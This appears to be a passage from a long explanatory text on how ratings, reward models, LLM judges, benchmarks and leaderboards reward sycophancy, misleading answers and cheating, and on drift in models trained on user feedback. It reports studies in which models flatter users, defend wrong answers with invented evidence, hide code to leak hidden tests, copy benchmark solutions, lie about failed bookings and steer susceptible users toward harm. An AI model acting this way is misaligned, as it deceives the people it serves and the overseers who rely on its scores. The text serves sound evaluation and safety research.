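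Raters' preferences may also add little sycophancy to a model that is already sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured how often the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions or protected the user's self-image. After the models had learned to imitate example responses, but before preference training, they already had at least 92 per cent of their later sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

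A developer who wants less sycophancy should therefore examine the example responses as well as the preference data. Human approval may still have influenced the earlier stage, because people may have chosen some of those examples, or an already sycophantic model may have written them.

### What people trust when an assistant takes their side

Factual mistakes are easier to study than personal advice, where an assistant can flatter someone without stating anything false. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared responses from 11 models with human judgements of users' actions. They tested four proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. An LLM judge measured how often each model explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do,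 counting only responses that took a clear position.

On 3,027 requests for advice, the models affirmed the user's action 48 per cent more than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They selected only posts where the community had judged against the poster, so the human rate of affirmation was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent a document, the models affirmed the action 47 per cent of the time. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49 per cent more often than people do, seems to be the average of these three results.

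Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States examined how such responses affect users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts where the community had sided against the poster. Each participant read one response, which either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community's verdict. The first experiment (804 people) also varied whether the response was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The second (801 people) varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The sycophantic version of the model affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

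After affirming responses, participants felt more in the right, by 2.04, 1.53 and 1.04 points on a seven-point scale in the three experiments. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. In messages to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had read an affirming response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

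In the first and third experiments, participants also rated the affirming response about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model's competence 6 to 8 per cent more and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest. Warmth of tone had no significant effect on quality ratings or willingness to use the model again, so the affirmation itself seems to explain the preference. Participants trusted the response more when they believed a person had written it, but flattery changed their judgement just as much when they believed it came from an AI.

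Each person saw only one kind of response, so these experiments resemble a thumbs-up rating more than a side-by-side vote. Someone who had read both kinds might have noticed the flattery. The comparison responses expressed outright disapproval, so part of the difference may come from people marking down criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral responses as approval. The figure for returning measures what people said they intended to do, and a developer would have to check it against actual visits. In the live chats, no outside judge had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

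### Answers that raters cannot check

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers checked the judgements about passages against answers from untimed readers, and those about programs against a full set of tests. They paid raters more for correct judgements.

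One model for the reading questions was trained against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another against a reward model built from human judgements of similar answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote simple tests. In all three settings, approval rose but correctness barely changed. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

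| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time checking the trained models, using the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training and slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could still pass the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

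Later work casts doubt on how much of this would occur under ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. A model trained this way can rarely learn to answer correctly, but it can learn to sound persuasive. The code also truncated about a third of the programming prompts.

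They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward rose with it. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passages accounts for most of the improvement. Because the reward still came from a model of people's votes, the result suggests that such votes can favour accuracy if the reward model is given the evidence and the language model can find the answer.

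The correction is limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Evaluators in the original experiment did approve 70 per cent of one model's wrong answers, which is still a warning about quick judgements of long material, whatever caused the model to write that way. A developer can check for the same weakness by having experts grade a sample of approved responses and calculating how often the usual raters approve the wrong ones. They should repeat the check after training, because wrong answers may have become more convincing.

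### Ratings before and after users act

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for an assistant to distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Examples include confirming that a user is the victim of a conspiracy, declaring a partner "toxic" and writing a breakup message for the user to send unchanged. An automated classifier examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000.

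The researchers applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average conversation.

The ratings changed when the text contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who appeared to have acted against their own values, or adopted value judgements that were not their own, rated their conversations well below average. Some users immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

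This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. Anthropic cautions that people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and that they tend to rate conversations that stood out as very good or very bad. The drop in ratings after harmful actions also results partly from how those cases were identified, since the classifier often relied on expressions of regret.

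The signal used for training does not necessarily favour the responses that users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, on 360 synthetic prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. They used it to select the best of up to 32 responses per prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting from more responses did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones, although users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would have suggested a rise. The preference model did not discourage these responses either, so a developer could not rely on it to remove them.

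A developer can separate immediate liking from later benefit by asking users for a second rating. A week after a conversation, the developer could ask a random sample of users what they did with the advice and whether they would want the same response again, then compare the answers with the original ratings. If responses that agree with the user are rated higher than others at first but lower a week later, training on the first ratings would favour a trait that users reject once they have seen its consequences. Users who still hold a false belief may rate the response highly both times, so an expert has to check the factual claims in those conversations separately.

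## Testing what automated judges and benchmarks reward

People can rate only a small share of what a model writes, so programs supply most of the signals used to select behaviour during training and many of those used before release. A reward model's scores can be wrong because the raters it learned from chose badly or because it learned the wrong pattern from their choices. An LLM judge's scores can reflect biases from its own earlier training. A test suite runs the code a model has written, but its results are reliable only for the behaviour the tests cover. A leaderboard combines many votes or scores into a ranking of finished models, but the ranking also reflects chance and how many versions each developer entered.

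Benchmarks and reward models can favour different language models. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ranked more than 4,000 language models by their combined score on standard benchmarks, then by reward models for helpfulness and honesty. Among models with at least 70 billion weights, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.04 to 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to between 0.33 and 0.71 when the researchers gave more weight to the benchmark questions that best predicted the reward models' preferences. The reward models stood in for people, so a benchmark adjusted in this way would reproduce the reward models' errors.

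### Matched responses for reward models and judges

A developer can test automated evaluators on the same kind of matched pairs used with human raters, and compare the two sets of choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

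The researchers used 100 questions per feature. Each sycophancy question expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions were mostly about language-processing research, where a specific answer is clearly better. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged four features, and the researchers judged vagueness because those questions required expertise. The automated evaluators were four open reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

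On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5 per cent and 20.9 per cent. Disagreement exceeded 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. It was lowest for structure, at about 15 per cent, because people usually preferred the structured version too.

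The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's responses are sycophantic and a judge selects one of every two responses (best-of-2). If the judge prefers the sycophantic response in 80 per cent of pairs that contain one of each kind, 29.6 per cent of the selected responses would be sycophantic. If people chose instead, with their even split, the share would stay at 20 per cent. The sycophantic versions were rewrites meant to validate the user's view and mirror their wording, so this result is more about agreeable language than about confirming factual mistakes.

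The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but often on different questions, so their choice differed from the human majority's in 40.6 per cent of those pairs. A developer who compared only the overall rates would have missed this. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human labels. The annotators' agreement rate on sycophancy was 74.1 per cent, counting a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which means that all three agreed on fewer than a quarter of the pairs.

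The training data explains part of the problem. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, annotators had chosen the structured response 65.5 per cent of the time when the other was unstructured, and the response with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. Lists and technical terms often accompany better content in ordinary data, so a reward model can learn to reward them for their own sake. In the matched pairs, where the content stayed roughly the same, the added features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and clearly positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

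To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response, and kept the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary comparisons. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

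| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

There is firm evidence that the correction improved the match with people only for vagueness and jargon, where the interval excludes zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the apparent rise in disagreement on sycophancy to overcorrection, because the reward models already chose sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did before the correction. But a developer who thinks that raters are too fond of flattery may want a reward model that disagrees with them, and would then need expert labels instead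 of the human majority as the standard. The study did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so it is unknown how much the correction would change a deployed assistant.

### Judges that score related models

A judge may also favour a response because of the model that wrote it. But a strong judge may score its own answers highly simply because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares those scores with "gold" judgements that stand in for the answers' actual quality.

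*Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses too highly. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. For the leading judges, the bias was about as large as the score gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

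Estimates of how much judges favour their own or related models vary widely. *UDA* (2025) compared judges on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions, and found that some overrated their own answers by as much as 90 per cent relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38 per cent. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much more often a judge picked its own family's model than the other judges did. The difference was +3.8 points for a Gemma judge, +2.6 for a Llama judge and −2.8 for a Qwen judge. Even these small effects matter in a close contest, since a candidate that would win 49 per cent of comparisons with an unbiased judge would win 52.8 per cent if the judge added 3.8 points.

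In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and concealing the models' identities removed only about 8 per cent of this bias. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If judges favour text that they would have been likely to write, a developer who uses a judge from the same family to train a new model will push that model toward the family's habits, whether or not they are useful.

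### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard ranks models by votes in head-to-head contests, using the Bradley–Terry model to turn wins and losses into a score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and reported that some developers tested many private variants of a model before releasing one. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The Arena published scores only for models that their developers released, so the other variants' scores could remain unpublished.

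Suppose a developer enters several equally good variants, each with a true score of 1200. Chance in the votes adds an error to each score, with a standard deviation of 10 points (a 95 per cent interval of about ±20). The highest of ten scores will average 1215, although no variant is better than 1200. The table also covers a case where the variants' true scores differ, again with a standard deviation of 10 points.

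| Variants tested | Best score, equal variants | Best score, differing variants | True score of that winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 | 1208 | 1204 |
| 10 | 1215 | 1222 | 1211 |
| 27 | 1220 | 1228 | 1214 |
| 50 | 1222 | 1232 | 1216 |

When the variants differ, half of the winner's lead is luck, because the true differences and the errors have the same spread. Luck would account for more of the lead if the variants were more alike. With new votes, the winner's score would fall to the value in the last column.

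Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, as they should. This is correct, but it also means that differences this small don't justify the ranking.

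The two sides differ most on the size of the inflation. Singh and colleagues give two simulated figures, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from 20, which cannot both follow from the same spread of scores. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In the simple calculation above, that figure implies an error of about five points per score. LMArena also said that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the Arena and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters models in it.

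On his blog, Simon Willison criticised the Arena's first reply for ignoring the incentive to enter dozens of models and publish only the best. Fresh votes can correct the winner's score, but they don't change which model was chosen. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In the Arena, the best model is the one voters like most, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these voters tend to prefer the more agreeable response. Testing 27 variants could therefore select for agreeableness even if every score were exact.

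Developers can also train for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena objected that an LLM judge scores ArenaHard's 500 questions, so the result does not show that human votes would rise as much.

### Tests that reject correct work

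A test suite can reward something other than skill, even though it does not depend on taste. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a bug, and its repair must pass tests that it cannot see. Developers used the benchmark to compare new models until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in it.

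OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found material faults in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. The tests for one problem required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so many valid repairs failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functions the description did not specify.

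A model can pass such tests if it has seen the original repair during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one, it recalled which software version had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. A developer who chose between leading models by this score might therefore be choosing the one that had memorised more of the benchmark.

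OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher put the number at 200, and a review by engineers put it at 249. Some tests were again too strict, but others covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks.

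The best pass rate on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes).

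### When a shortcut counts as success

Copying the solution is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that its measurement of the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

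| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

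If an automated test rewards cheating, training on its score will make cheating more common, and other misconduct may spread with it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an experiment on training with exploitable rewards. Measured misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends, rose clearly when models learned to hack the reward. Runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. The comparison was not randomised, so the runs that discovered the hack may have differed in other ways.

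Changing the training prompt largely prevented the spread. Models trained with an "inoculation prompt", which presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, had misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack. This may be because exploiting the test no longer meant breaking a rule, so training did not reinforce rule-breaking in general. The researchers also tried to teach models the same idea in advance by training them on artificial documents. These models expressed the belief that hacking was acceptable, even in debate, but this did not prevent the spread. An inoculation prompt also does not fix the test, which still rewards the shortcut.

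A lower rate of detected cheating does not necessarily mean that a model cheats less. METR warns that if future models show fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection. A developer who repeatedly discards the versions caught cheating could end up with a model that cheats less or one that hides its cheating better, and the detected rate would fall in both cases.

### Stronger optimisation against the same evaluator

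An evaluator that works well on ordinary responses may fail once a model has trained against it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the best-known early experiment, by Gao and colleagues in 2023. They used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators and optimised a language model against an imperfect imitation of it. The score from the fixed reward model rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell. Other researchers later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

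Later work disagrees about whether the decline is inevitable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says it is for a broad class of methods that select among sampled responses. Wahi, drawing on a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, describes four possible curves: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The view that decline is not inevitable is more convincing, because an evaluator's errors do not always change which responses it ranks highest. It is still unclear how much optimisation a set of preference data can support, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* says that earlier research often took the reward model as given.

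Accuracy can begin to fall very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a reward and measured its accuracy separately. On 84 held-out questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45 of a planned 476, while the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. The estimated KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The responses had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The paper calls the strategy abstention, so part of the lost accuracy may come from questions the model avoided.

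Revising a prompt, like training, can cause this failure. Wahi reports that after an automated process revised a production system's prompt, an LLM judge's pass rate for the system's reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Checks before a score decides anything

A developer can begin by having the evaluator score responses whose quality is already known. These should include correct answers that solve the problem in different ways, as well as incomplete answers, persuasive wrong ones and deliberate exploits. Any correct answers that fail show where the evaluator is too strict, and a model could learn to produce the kinds of bad answer that pass. For a coding benchmark, some problems should be new and private, so that no model being tested can have seen their solutions.

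For each unwanted trait, the developer should then run matched pairs and record how often the evaluator chooses the response with the trait and how often it disagrees with people or experts on the same pair. The developer should show an LLM judge each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever response comes first or last. If a candidate model is from the same family as the judge, judges from other families should score the same responses, because a lead that appears only under the candidate's own family's judge is not established.

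Scoring the same model twice shows how much of a difference between scores could be due to chance. If the true scores of two candidates differ by five points and each measured score has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the worse candidate will score higher 36 per cent of the time. The developer should rescore the winner on fresh questions or votes and report how many variants it compared.

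Someone also has to read the highest-scoring responses, because exploits are concentrated there. Even if a random sample of 100 responses contains no exploits, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. If exploits are found, the developer can calculate the score twice, as METR did, counting cheating as failure in one calculation and as success in the other. If the two scores favour different candidates, the developer should fix the test before choosing.

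An evaluator that passes these checks before training may fail them afterwards, so the developer should repeat them on the trained model's responses. The developer should also keep at least one measure of quality out of both the training reward and the choice of checkpoint. If the reward keeps rising while that measure falls, the developer should stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint.

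## Detecting drift in models updated on user response

Drift is a change in a trait over successive versions of a model. A signal that favours a trait only slightly can still cause large drift if the developer collects it again from each new version. Researchers have produced drift deliberately with simulated users, and OpenAI and Cursor have each described cases in their own products. The scores that developers were trying to raise usually improved while the unwanted trait became more common, so only a separate measurement could have revealed the problem.

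### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a model on the reactions of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the model talked with another language model, which played the user and rated the responses from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the weights with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. Each new round used the updated model, and training continued until the ratings levelled off.

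| Situation | What the model learned to do | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Encourage it | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, change the subject or discourage the booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| A user is undecided about a risky action | Leave out the risks and encourage it | 8.4 | 9.5 |
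| A user asks a slanted political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.8 | 9.6 |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy-style chat, the trained model encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a food critic's visit. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

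Some of the behaviour spread to situations outside the training data. A model trained only to advise undecided users also learned to lie about bookings, and its mean rating on booking conversations rose from 2.9 to 7.7. A developer who tests a model only on the kind of conversation it was trained on could miss such a change.

The simulation made harmful behaviour unusually rewarding. The booking tool failed every time, and users who followed harmful advice always reported a good experience afterwards. A real traveller would eventually arrive at the hotel, find no reservation, and might complain. Williams and colleagues did not test the models on real users, partly because doing so would be unethical. Their results show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

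### A small group of susceptible users

Williams and colleagues first assumed that every user in the therapy-style chats would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. They then made only 2 per cent of users susceptible in this way. The model could see a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as easily influenced and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users but still gave the others appropriate advice. In one example, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model helped the independent user look for the causes of his anger, but told the susceptible one to shout at his staff and family more often.

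The ratings explain why training produced this split. Training a model only on susceptible users raised their mean rating from 4.3 to 8.6, but when the model was tested on the other users, the mean rating from that group fell from 6.8 to 1.4. If a model could not tell the two groups apart, encouraging harm would raise its average rating only if more than about 55 per cent of users were susceptible. A model that can tell them apart gains by encouraging harm only with susceptible users, however few there are.

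A developer tracking average satisfaction would have seen what looked like an ordinary improvement and missed the problem. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, training raised their mean rating from 4.3 to 6.5 and everyone else's from 6.8 to 7.1. The average across all users rose from about 6.7 to 7.1, and only about a tenth of that rise came from the susceptible users.

A developer can look for targeting by sending the model the same message with different user profiles and comparing the responses. In the therapy example, the developer would keep the message about anger and change only the description of the user's character. But the developer may not know which details to change. In a follow-up experiment where half the users were susceptible, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model still learned to encourage harm in users who liked red. It learned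 this faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility.

The model could tell the two groups apart without a profile if the conversation lasted long enough. When both groups began with identical messages, it distinguished them by their later replies, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in about 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others. A developer should therefore also read the highest-rated conversations, because they may reveal targeting based on details nobody thought to test.

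### Safety data and filters

Mixing safety training into each round did little to prevent the harmful behaviour in therapy-style chats. Williams and colleagues tried two public datasets of preferred and rejected responses, including HH-RLHF, and the behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. But this mixture improved the model's scores on standard tests. The sycophancy column below gives the average change in accuracy when a user hinted at an answer or rejected one. The toxicity column gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

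| Model | Sycophancy: change in accuracy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on user ratings | 14 points | 12% |
| All therapy-chat users susceptible | 21 points | 18% |
| 2% of therapy-chat users susceptible | 13 points | 10% |
| All susceptible, with safety data added | 6 points | 4% |

A developer who relied on these tests would have thought the model with added safety data was much safer than the original. The tests detected some harm when every user was susceptible, but none when only 2 per cent were. The test questions were general and lacked the details that triggered the harmful behaviour.

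The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data before each update. They tried a general instruction, a list of written principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that kept the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was consistently the best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage the user from booking instead. For example, when one user worried that subtitles might be tiring, the trained model agreed and suggested watching a shorter film before buying a festival pass, without mentioning that the ticket system had failed.

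The filters failed for different reasons in different situations. In therapy-style chats and political questions, they removed most of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained. In booking and advice conversations, they often failed to detect the manipulation. This happened in the booking conversations although the filter's instructions stated that the user could not see tool errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

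A better measurement for the booking assistant would be the share of failed bookings in which it tells the user that the booking failed. The software logs each error, so a program can find the failed bookings without judging whether a reply sounds manipulative. The share falls whether the model lies, changes the subject or talks the user out of the booking. Reading the model's reasoning may be less useful. When Williams and colleagues let trained models reason in private, the reasoning mostly justified the actions that training had rewarded.

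### Three simulated markets

Williams and colleagues chose situations in which users would reward harm. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the more ordinary goals of selling products, winning votes and getting likes on social media. They trained two models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

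For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, following short biographies of fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Each model made one pass through 1,024 training examples per task, so the experiment measured a single round of selection.

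El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for unwanted traits in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table gives the percentage of messages with each trait.

| Trait | Qwen before | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
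| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Eighteen of the 20 comparisons with the untrained models show an increase. Both exceptions are for Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent with text feedback. Qwen's rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent under the same method. Both models became more successful with the audience, so success did not require more disinformation.

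The labels are broader than the behaviour the researchers measured. "Disinformation" means any number that is not in the source, so a trivial invented figure counts but a serious falsehood without numbers does not. In one post about a bombing, the model gave the death toll as 80 when the source reported at least 78. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". People checked 20 examples for each trait and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had missed four of the ten messages they considered unsafe encouragement.

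The paper's abstract makes some results look more closely connected than they are. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama after text feedback. For elections, it pairs a 4.9 per cent gain from Llama with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen. Only the social media figures describe one model trained with one method. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, so a gain of 6.3 per cent means the trained model won 56.3 per cent of the time.

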